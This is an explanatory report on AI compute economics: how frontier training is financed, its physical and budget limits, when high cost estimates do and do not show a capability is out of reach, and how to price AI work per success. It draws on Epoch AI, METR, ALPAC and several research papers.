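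Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for this out of their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow only 23 percent. If those trends, measured through March 2026, continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028. The Next Web reports that the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

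None of these companies is losing money, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its useful life. But after the crossing, they can keep increasing investment only by using up savings, borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

### A larger share of the chips

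A laboratory can grow faster than the AI industry for a while by taking over chips that others would have used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with the laboratories at Google, Meta and xAI, they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, social media recommendation systems and other uses.

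Suppose the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two companies' share of the world's AI computing power doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. More recently, Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total grows at that rate, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world in less than three and a half years.

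They cannot grow faster than the industry after that. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. If the industry spent $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled that annually, it would spend $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

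Progress would continue after this point, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add chips to those they already have, and each year's chips are better. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year when capital spending goes flat, and that chips then improve by 35 percent a year. If no chips wear out, the world's computing power grows by a factor of about 1.8 in the first year and 1.6 in the second, and its growth then slows toward a factor of 1.35 a year.

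### Who lends the money

A laboratory can borrow the money for its data centers if lenders are willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the borrowing behind Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. At the time, Anthropic's revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to the project, most of it early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

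About $34.5 billion of this is for Google's TPU chips. A company created only for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, who fall into three groups.

| Lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first group | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Broadcom covers losses |
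| Senior, second group | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom covers losses |
| Junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None, and they are repaid last |

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover the senior lenders' losses up to a reported $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the full amount was outstanding, and the chips sold for $15 billion. The senior lenders would receive that money, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion they were owed, and the junior lenders would lose everything. The real losses would probably be smaller, because the lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages and Anthropic repays some of it along the way.

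The buildings have similar financing. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Fluidstack, which will rent them and provide the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent, but it isn't promising that builders will finish on time. The developer has made that promise at one site, Lake Mariner, and lenders still charge 7.75 percent interest.

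Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on the growth of compute. The Anthropic case supports this for projects of tens of billions of dollars, but lenders relied on Anthropic's promise alone for only 13 percent of the money for chips. For most of the rest, they relied on a guarantee from Broadcom. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028, which would mean roughly $700 billion of debt at the price of the first deal. Guarantees could also lose value if demand for AI fell sharply, because several laboratories might stop paying while Broadcom and Google were losing sales.

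### Power, chips and customers

Even a company with enough money can't get a data center site with electricity immediately, because each site needs permits and a large connection to the grid. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company expects to have more than ten in 2027. At $38 billion for a typical gigawatt site, ten more gigawatts would cost $380 billion. Anthropic avoided some of the delay by using five sites from several developers, the largest with 430 megawatts. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity at xAI's existing data centers, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

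Chip makers have their own shortages. Epoch AI found that fast memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory to processors) limited output in 2025, not the processors themselves. Such a shortage can last for years if manufacturers have to build new factories, but it limits the rate of growth and doesn't set a fixed maximum.

Lohn and Musser worried more about coordination. Chips in a large run spend much of their time exchanging results, and some experts doubted that developers could split the work among many more of them. The largest run they described used 4,480 chips. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used 100,000, so engineers have since solved much of this problem.

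Training also uses chips that could serve customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand for their output about tenfold. The demand figure comes from rough indicators, such as the amount of text that Google's models process. Capacity may also be growing faster for some kinds of work, since Epoch AI reported in November that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. But if demand does outgrow capacity, a laboratory has to turn away paying customers to train a larger model.

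### The longest useful training run

Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It attributes roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Training times can't keep growing like this for long, because chips and methods improve while a run is under way.

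A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better technology. If better chips and methods together multiply what an hour of training achieves by g each year, the best choice is:

length of run in years = 1 ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI assumes that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the present trend, developers would reach that length in May 2027. The 90 percent intervals are 6 to 14 months for the length and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date.

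A developer loses little if its run is a few months off the best length. With the same numbers, a run of a year achieves only about 6 percent less than the best one, and a run of four months about 20 percent less. Astra's reported 90 to 120 days may therefore have been a sensible choice. A developer can also make runs larger instead of longer, but it then needs more chips and power at once.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

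If spending grows more slowly, how much later do capabilities arrive? Whitfill and colleagues answer this for time horizons with their model, in which the growth of horizons is proportional to the growth of research compute:

future growth of horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, reported by the news site The Information. In these forecasts, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The researchers assumed growth would stay at the slower rate from 2030 on.

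| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If a horizon that used to double every 7 months begins to double every 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. Delays are also longer if compute has diminishing returns. There was a slight hint of this in the data from the Llama and Qwen models, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the projected delay for the one-week milestone rose from 2 years to 7.

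They call the scenario mainly illustrative, and its dates depend heavily on the starting point. They assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months without a slowdown. If the best models now have a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months, the horizon will reach one working month in about 14 months, around the start of 2028. The slowdown would then come too late to delay that milestone much, though it could still delay longer horizons. OpenAI also made its forecasts before revenue grew rapidly in 2026, so it may now plan to spend more.

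### Soon or much later

Carey noticed that some milestones, such as simulating the chemistry of a whole brain for 18 years, needed more compute than developers would reach before spending stopped growing. After that, Carey expected compute to grow only as fast as chips improved, which made such milestones "likely decades away". Likewise, any capability that doesn't arrive while spending is growing quickly may take much longer, because developers will then approach it more slowly.

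Suppose a capability needs up to ten billion times the effective compute of today's largest run, and every factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the true requirement. Each factor of ten that developers cross then adds 10 percentage points to their chance of success. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has recently grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. In the table, "after the build-up" means that each year budgets grow 3 percent, in line with the economy, and chips get 1.35 times better.

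| Situation | Growth of compute per year | Gain from better methods per year | Chance of success per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the build-up | 4.5 times | 3 times | 11% |
| After it, methods improve as before | 1.4 times | 3 times | 6% |
| After it, methods slow along with compute | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 2.5% |
| After it, AI speeds up research | 1.4 times | 9 times | 11% |

These are the chances as judged today. If the capability had not arrived by the end of the build-up, that would rule out the low requirements and raise every later chance, but by the same factor in each of the last three rows.

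The effect of a slowdown therefore depends mostly on where better methods come from. If researchers can keep finding them without more compute, the yearly chance falls by a little less than half. If they need ever larger experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it falls by more than three-quarters. Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence for the second assumption. They find that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a kind of gain that developers no longer get when they stop increasing the scale. Scharre (2024) adds in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that leading laboratories have begun to withhold information about their methods, which could slow progress for everyone else.

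AI systems that do research could cancel the effect, but in this example they would have to raise the yearly gain from better methods from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents much more than they used to, but this doesn't show that methods are improving faster, because the agents may mostly do work that wasn't limiting the researchers' progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such speedup in their model, so its results aren't evidence against one.

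The years after 2018 show the risk of drawing the conclusion too early. Carey's middle estimate for simulating a brain through childhood was about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the old trend would have reached around the end of 2021, but the trend broke. If compute had then gone back to doubling about every 20 months, its pace before deep learning according to Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, reaching that amount would have taken almost 20 years from AlphaGo Zero. At the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, that much compute costs about $1 billion, so developers may have reached it by 2026. Growth slowed only somewhat because the largest runs still cost very little compared with what companies could afford. Companies have less room to increase their spending now that capital spending on AI is already near 1 percent of world output.

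Spending on a single run still has more room to grow than spending across the industry. If the cost of a run keeps rising 2.4 times a year from $1 billion in 2026, it reaches $20 billion in early 2030 and $100 billion about two years later. Scharre puts the limit for a private company in the tens of billions of dollars, below Cotra's figure of $100 billion for 2040. On these figures, the limits on the industry's chips and on a single budget could slow the laboratories at about the same time.

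### What a national project could buy

A government could pool the money and chips of many companies for one training run. In 2025, Epoch AI imagined an American project with a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, almost 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The project's main advantage would be concentration, because the AI industry divides its chips among many companies and uses. One percent of American GDP is about $330 billion a year, only a third of the annual rate at which the industry is already investing. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second at peak. At 35 percent utilization, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lasting 8.6 months would take about 25 million H100s. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If that total grows 2.5 times a year, it will be about 60 million in spring 2027, when the run would have to start.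 The project would then need two-fifths of the world's AI chips.

Without such a project, private developers would reach the same size in spring 2029 if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold each year from GPT-4, so the project would gain less than a year and a half. It would gain more if private growth slowed before then, but a government that began in late 2026 would have only a few months to collect the chips and find power for them.

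## When does a high cost estimate show that a capability is out of reach?

If budgets have limits, some capabilities may cost more than anyone can pay. It is hard to show that a particular capability is one of them, because an estimate gives the price of a method, and there may be many ways to build the same thing. The cost of the capability is the cost of the cheapest:

cost of capability = smallest of (cost of method A, cost of method B, and so on)

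The cost of any one method is only an upper limit on what a system costs to build. If one known method costs $10 billion, the cheapest costs $10 billion or less. Showing that a group with $1 billion can't build the system takes a lower limit, and lower limits are rare. Someone would have to show that every method costs more than $1 billion, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

Even experts can mistake the work a known method takes for the least work any method could take. The school method for multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about a million small multiplications. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better, reasoning that people had been multiplying for thousands of years and would presumably have found a shortcut if one existed. Within about a week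 Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at his seminar, found a method that needs only about 59,000.

Kolmogorov's reasoning had some merit. If many able people have looked hard for a more efficient method and failed, they probably won't find one next year. But past failure is weak evidence about the distant future, especially if few people have looked hard.

### Machine translation in 1966

For about ten years the American government paid researchers to program computers to translate Russian science into English. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the agencies funding this work. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machine and human translation on quality, speed and cost.

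| Type of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force's own translators | $40 |
| Machine output corrected by editors | $36 |
| Contract translators | $33 |
| Freelance specialists, through a government service | $21.60 |
| Uncorrected machine output | $7.63 |

Correcting the machine's output cost more than hiring a good freelancer. The uncorrected output was cheap, but it made slow reading, so the committee also counted the readers' time:

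saving = human price − machine price − hourly pay × readers × extra hours per reader

Readers' time cost $10 an hour, including overhead. They took 0.08 hours to read 1,000 words of good English and, according to one experiment, twice as long to read machine output. Machine translation therefore cost an extra 80 cents per reader for every 1,000 words, so eighteen readers were enough to cancel its $13.97 price advantage. At one agency, about 90 percent of translations went out in 175 copies. With 175 readers, machine translation cost about $126 more per 1,000 words overall.

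In another test the committee cited, readers of machine output were only 21 percent slower, which would raise the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers. But in physics their comprehension was also 29 percent lower, which the formula leaves out.

With 175 readers, the extra reading time cost $140, several times the whole price of a human translation. Even free computers would not have made machine translation as cheap as human translation, but better output would have. The economic case against machine translation therefore depended almost entirely on its quality, which might improve if researchers found a better method.

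The committee was right about the systems of the day, and right that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the affair, agrees that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money spent on them. These findings didn't show that machines would never translate well or cheaply, and the committee didn't quite claim that. It printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT. Yngve thought researchers still lacked basic knowledge and could not tell when they would get it. But he expected automatic translation to become economical, if it was possible at all, because computers were improving so quickly.

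Many readers still drew the stronger conclusion. According to Hutchins, scientists and the public came to see machine translation as hopeless, and substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, though a few projects continued. But the committee had printed clumsy output from four systems, and one of them was probably a forerunner of Systran, which the Air Force adopted in 1970.

Hutchins also faults the committee for considering only the American government's need for Russian documents. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanize an industry with fewer than 5,000 workers and about $22 million a year in business, but those figures measured demand at the prices human translators charged. The committee knew that agencies wanted five times as many translations as one free program could supply, and dismissed this on the grounds that demand for almost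 anything free is insatiable. Yet the unmet demand was a sign that a much cheaper method would find a much larger market.

Researchers eventually replaced hand-written rules with programs that learn from translated text. The organizers of WMT, a yearly translation contest, have experts mark the errors in each system's output and in a human translation of the same text. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Experts found errors in 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair, so a more careful translator might still have ranked first.

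### The price of fewer mistakes

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, estimated what future progress would cost. They collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as recognizing pictures and answering questions, and measured how much more compute researchers had used as error rates fell. They fitted this formula:

compute = constant × (1 ÷ error rate)^k

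On ImageNet, the error rate is the share of test pictures for which a model's first guess is wrong. Counting the operations a network needs to process one picture gave a k of about 9, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 13.9, while estimating training compute from the hardware gave about 14. Halving the error takes 2^k times as much compute, or 512 times as much if k is 9.

They also argued from statistical theory that k cannot be below 4 for models of this kind. Halving the error takes at least four times as much data, and the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows at least sixteenfold.

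In 2020 the best model had an error rate of 11.5 percent and cost about $1 million to train. The table shows what lower error rates would cost under different assumptions. The last two rows are Thompson and colleagues' projections, and the others come from applying their formula to the same starting point.

| How compute grows as error falls | Cost of 5% error | Cost of 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 4th power, the theoretical minimum | $28 million | $17 billion |
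| 9th power | $1.8 billion | $3.5 × 10^15 |
| About the 14th power | $10^11 | $10^20 |
| Exponentially | $10^19 | $10^112 |

The exponential curve fitted past data about as well as the power law did, but it predicts a price 100 million times as high for reaching a 5 percent error rate. The theoretical minimum is the only one of these estimates meant as a lower limit, and many companies could afford the price it gives.

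Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They offered the figures as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and claimed only that deep learning could not reach these targets "along current trends". The $100 billion figure for a 5 percent error rate is therefore an estimate of what it would cost to get there if those trends continued, although without that condition it can be mistaken for the cost of getting there by any method.

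Later results on ImageNet took less compute than the formula predicts, though not vastly less. The model with the 11.5 percent error rate trained for 6 days on about 1,000 of Google's TPU v3 chips. In 2022 Google's CoCa reached 9.0 percent after about 5 days on 2,048 TPU v4 chips, which are a little over twice as fast. At full speed those chips could do about 2.4 × 10^23 operations in that time, roughly four times as many as the earlier model's chips could do in 6 days. The formula predicts that the improvement would take 9 times as much compute if k is 9, and about 31 times as much if k is 14.

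Models published through 2023 still had error rates above 7 percent. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6 percent of the labels on ImageNet's test pictures are wrong, so a system that named every picture correctly would miss the 5 percent target no matter how much was spent on it.

The method failed badly on another test, MS COCO, in which a model must find and identify the objects in a picture. Thompson and colleagues projected that reducing the error from 46.7 to 30 percent would cost $10^15. On the same curve, reaching 34 percent would cost about $3 trillion and take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A model called Co-DETR reached 34 percent by 2023. GPT-4, one of the largest training runs of the time, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Co-DETR was a far smaller model, so the projection was too high by a factor of more than 10,000. In the older papers, researchers had added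 a great deal of hardware for small improvements in object detection, which put k at around 50. The formula was based on how those researchers had used compute, and newer methods used it much more efficiently.

### A proof about every method

A mathematical proof can give a lower limit because it can cover all methods, including those nobody has invented. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. This means that, for every method, the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so large cases can take longer than the age of the universe.

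They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out her task. She can draw examples from a source, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. From these she has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses a suitable behavior slightly more often than chance:

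P(the program's choice is suitable) ≥ (suitable behaviors ÷ all behaviors) + ε

The margin ε can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly as the situations become more complex, and she doesn't have to succeed every time. These requirements are very weak, so it would be a strong result if no fast method could meet them.

For the proof, van Rooij and colleagues connect Ingenia's task to a known hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method can always do this. But anyone with a fast method for Ingenia's task could give it the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the answers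 had a pattern. A fast method for her task would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is apparently impossible.

Guerzhoy objects that this argument requires a method to work on every source of examples a computer can quickly generate, while Ingenia only needs one that works on human behavior. Human behavior is highly structured; chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof also covers sources that produce answers with cryptographic functions designed to hide any pattern, and computer scientists have long known that no fast method can learn all such sources. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument depends on human behavior being one of these hard cases, which they haven't shown.

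The same proof would also rule out things that computers already do. If we replace "human behavior" with "the label of an ImageNet picture", every step still holds, so learning to label ImageNet would be intractable too. So would the trivial task of learning to tell light pictures from dark ones.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behavior is unlearnable because people can carry out algorithms by hand, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become easy if the examples include the written steps, but if they don't, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages in a code whose key is secret.

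A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suits pictures. Showing that no bias suits human behavior would require a precise mathematical description of that behavior, which nobody has. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable.

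Even a correct proof of intractability would show only how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, not how much a problem of a particular size requires. A task that takes 2^(n/100) steps for a problem of size n is intractable, but when n is 1,000 it takes only 1,024 steps.

### Evolution as a ceiling

Forecasters also use very high cost estimates to argue that a capability is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so a large enough computer could in principle repeat the process. The cost of repeating it would be an upper limit on the cost of human-level AI.

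Cotra's evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. She assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems, most of them tiny worms, were alive at any time, and that each nervous system did about 10^4 operations a second. That gives 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons.

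In a draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's estimate by estimating how much energy the Earth had received from the Sun and how much computation it could have powered. At the human brain's efficiency, the total is 6 × 10^40 FLOP. At the efficiency of the whole human body, which also spends energy on other things, it is 2 × 10^40. They treat these as upper limits because they expect most of that energy to have powered computation less efficiently than people do. Another version uses Landauer's principle, a physical minimum for the energy that computation requires, and gives a result four to six orders of magnitude higher, or very roughly 10^45. Cotra's estimate is above the two lower figures, but a factor of five hardly matters at this scale.

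At the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, 10^41 FLOP would cost about $1.7 × 10^23, more than a billion times the world's yearly output. The estimate can support the claim that human-level AI is possible at some price, but it gives no reason to expect anyone to build it by repeating evolution. It also doesn't show that human-level AI is unaffordable, because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and a more direct method could cost far less.

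The estimate may not even be a true upper limit. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. People would see a history like ours even if evolution produced intelligence on one suitable planet in a trillion. If the Earth was lucky, a single rerun would probably fail, and the cost has to include the failures:

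expected cost = cost of one run ÷ chance that a run succeeds

If only one run of simulated evolution in a million succeeds, the expected compute rises from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom find some evidence that intelligence didn't need extreme luck to evolve. Crows, elephants and octopuses became fairly intelligent on separate branches of evolution, which suggests that the steps from simple nervous systems to that level of intelligence weren't very improbable. This is weaker evidence about the step from such animals to humans, which happened only once.

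Animals also need a world to live in, and Cotra's estimate covers only their nervous systems. If a programmer used as much compute on the environment as on the animals, each square meter of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 operations a second, and a ten-meter square would get about as much as a good graphics card provides. That might be enough for a crude but useful world. Divided among 10^21 animals, however, the same compute comes to only 10^4 operations a second each. Giving each animal a graphics card's worth of compute for its environment would raise the total to about 10^49 FLOP. Nobody knows how detailed the world would have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find out but made little progress.

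### An argument from cost that works

A cost argument is much more convincing when it is about a particular method and date. Suppose a company wants to do a training run of 10^29 FLOP on a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization:

time = 10^29 ÷ (1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years

No such cluster can complete that run within a year, since it would take more than three years even at 100 percent utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would also cost about $140 billion, which a company that can spend $20 billion can't afford.

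This argument works because it assumes a fixed amount of computation and a fixed machine. The company might still be able to build a model as good as the one the run would have produced. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the same result will take about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP two years from now, and the same cluster could finish in under eleven months. Someone with eight million H100s could do the original run in a year.

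Whether a capability is too expensive depends on which method is being priced, whose budget the price exceeds, the date by which the capability is needed, and how fast the price is falling. For example, someone might say in late 2026 that an AI system able to develop a new drug from start to finish is out of reach because training it would cost $200 billion.

The $200 billion might be the price of a much larger version of today's models. If so, it is an upper limit on the cost, and only as reliable as the assumption that the larger model would work. If nobody knows a method that would work, that is the better objection, and the price does not strengthen it.

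Whether a high cost estimate puts a capability out of reach also depends on the budget. A company that can spend $20 billion on one run couldn't pay a cost equal to about 0.6 percent of a year's American GDP, but the American government could.

The date depends on how fast the price falls. If methods improve threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, the price falls about fourfold a year and reaches $20 billion in 2028. If only chips improve, that takes nearly eight years, until 2034. So even if the $200 billion estimate is right, it supports only the claim that no company with $20 billion to spend will build the system this way before about 2028, or 2034 if methods stop improving.

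## What does it cost to use a capability, and how fast does that cost fall?

A company can afford to build a capability that few customers can afford to use. Whether that happens depends on what customers pay for work the system gets right, compared with what a person would charge for the same work.

### The cost of a success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, include failed attempts in the price of finished work with a simple division:

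cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If a quarter of attempts succeed, a buyer needs four attempts on average, so a success costs four times as much as an attempt. If no attempt ever succeeds, the cost per success is infinite, however cheap the attempts are.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from an evaluation in which coding agents answered questions about large programs and wrote tests to catch errors in them. The first two columns of figures in the table give approximate results for three models, and the other two are calculated with the formula.

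| Model | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per success with $20 of checking per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.35 | 15% | $2.33 | $136 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | $1.15 | 35% | $3.29 | $60 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.90 | 40% | $4.75 | $55 |

The $20 pays an engineer $120 an hour for the ten minutes it takes to check whether an attempt succeeded. Adding it reverses the order of the models by cost. Gemini 3 Flash needs almost seven attempts for each success, so the engineer spends more than an hour checking them, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5.4. Flash is the cheapest of the three only if checking costs less than 25 cents an attempt, and GPT-5.4 is the cheapest if checking costs more than about $4. When a person has to check the work, a higher success rate can easily be worth a larger computing bill.

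A buyer can also use the cost per success to decide whether to try the system before hiring a person. Suppose the buyer lets GPT-5.4 try once, pays for the check, and hires an engineer if the attempt failed. The expected bill is:

$21.90 + 60% × engineer's price

This is less than the engineer's price if the engineer charges more than $54.75 for the task, the unrounded cost per success in the table.

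Buyers can sometimes do better by combining systems. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, gives an example of a company handling internal help requests, using real prices but invented success rates. A mid-priced model resolves 45 percent of the requests at 29 cents per success. If the company passes the failures to a more expensive model, it resolves 86 percent at 31 cents per success. The cheapest model costs 4.4 cents per attempt but succeeds only 12 percent of the time, so its successes are the most expensive, at 37 cents each.

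### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that a buyer can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, but the system may be unable to do some tasks at all. Raghavendra and colleagues ran every task three times. GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's coding software, succeeded in 43 percent of attempts across all task types. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded all three times on about 8 percent of tasks, but it did so on 29 percent. It must therefore be reliable at some tasks and much worse at others.

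In an extreme case, a model with a 40 percent success rate always succeeds at 40 percent of the tasks and always fails at the rest. If each attempt costs $1.90, a success costs $1.90 on the tasks the model can do, and no amount of money buys one on the others. The average cost per success, $4.75, is still correct for someone who submits a large batch of tasks once and keeps whatever works, but it is not the price of getting any particular task done.

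Erol and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the cost separately for each question in a test. Where a human expert would be cheaper than the model, or the model never succeeds, they use the expert's price. On AIME, a mathematics contest, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with an expert and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, available, and $2.85 with an expert and OpenAI's o1. But for adding two-digit numbers, which both models could do, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small model. Whether the stronger model is worth its price therefore depends on how hard the task is.

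The formula also assumes that the buyer recognizes failures, but a buyer who runs only automatic tests can miss many of them. SWE Atlas includes refactoring tasks, in which a programmer reorganizes code without changing what it does. In one comparison, eight models appeared to succeed on 60 to 80 percent of these tasks when automatic tests checked only whether the code still worked. When graders also checked that the models had finished reorganizing the code, no model succeeded on more than 39 percent.

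Having another model check an agent's work saves money, but that model may miss important failures. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple AI grader with a more thorough system that also used records of the agents' actions. The simple grader missed 44 percent of the safety violations that the thorough system detected, and 13 percent of the cases in which an agent failed to cope with a technical fault.

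Missed failures can cost more than the attempts and the checking. Suppose 5 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts fail without the engineer noticing, and each of these failures does $500 of damage. This adds $25 to the average cost of an attempt and raises the cost per success from $55 to $117. Nobody has measured either figure, and both would be very different for a draft email and a payment system.

### Ord's argument that costs are rising

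People often extend the trend in METR's time horizons to predict when AI systems will do a day's or a month's work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objects that the trend leaves out what the work costs. Over seven years, models became about 4,000 times larger and produced about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Developers also learned to run them much more efficiently, but the total cost of the longest tasks may still have risen enormously.

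A higher total would not matter much if the tasks had grown longer at the same rate, because a person also charges more for a longer task. Ord therefore asks how the hourly cost is changing:

hourly cost = cost of an attempt ÷ hours a skilled person needs for the same task

A system that spends $30 attempting a three-hour task has an hourly cost of $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord used a chart showing the time horizon each model reached at different costs, which METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model because METR wants to find the best a model can do at any price, so it keeps adding compute until performance stops improving, and sometimes goes far past that point.

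On this chart, the line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The curves for AI models bend because a model's time horizon at first grows faster than its budget, then more slowly, until extra money makes almost no difference. The hourly cost is lowest at the point where the horizon stops growing faster than the budget. Ord also marks a saturation point, where a 10 percent larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. He admits that this definition is somewhat arbitrary.

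The models' lowest hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The models cost much more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An attempt at a two-hour task therefore cost about $240, about 25 times the $10 for a 45-minute task, though the task was less than three times as long.

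The hourly cost of o3 reached $350 at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. An attempt at a task of that length cost about $525, while an engineer would charge $180. Since o3 fails half the time on such tasks, each success cost about $1,050, not counting the cost of checking the results.

Ord doubts these figures for OpenAI's models, which looked surprisingly expensive beside those from Anthropic and xAI. Their prices also appeared, from METR's page, to be estimates based on o1. He thinks the true costs could be several times lower. If o3 cost a quarter as much, it would cost about $88 an hour, less than the engineer, but its cost per success would still be higher than the engineer's, at $175 for each hour of human work. The chart also covered few models, and some of them did not submit their answers until the last moment, which distorts the ends of their curves.

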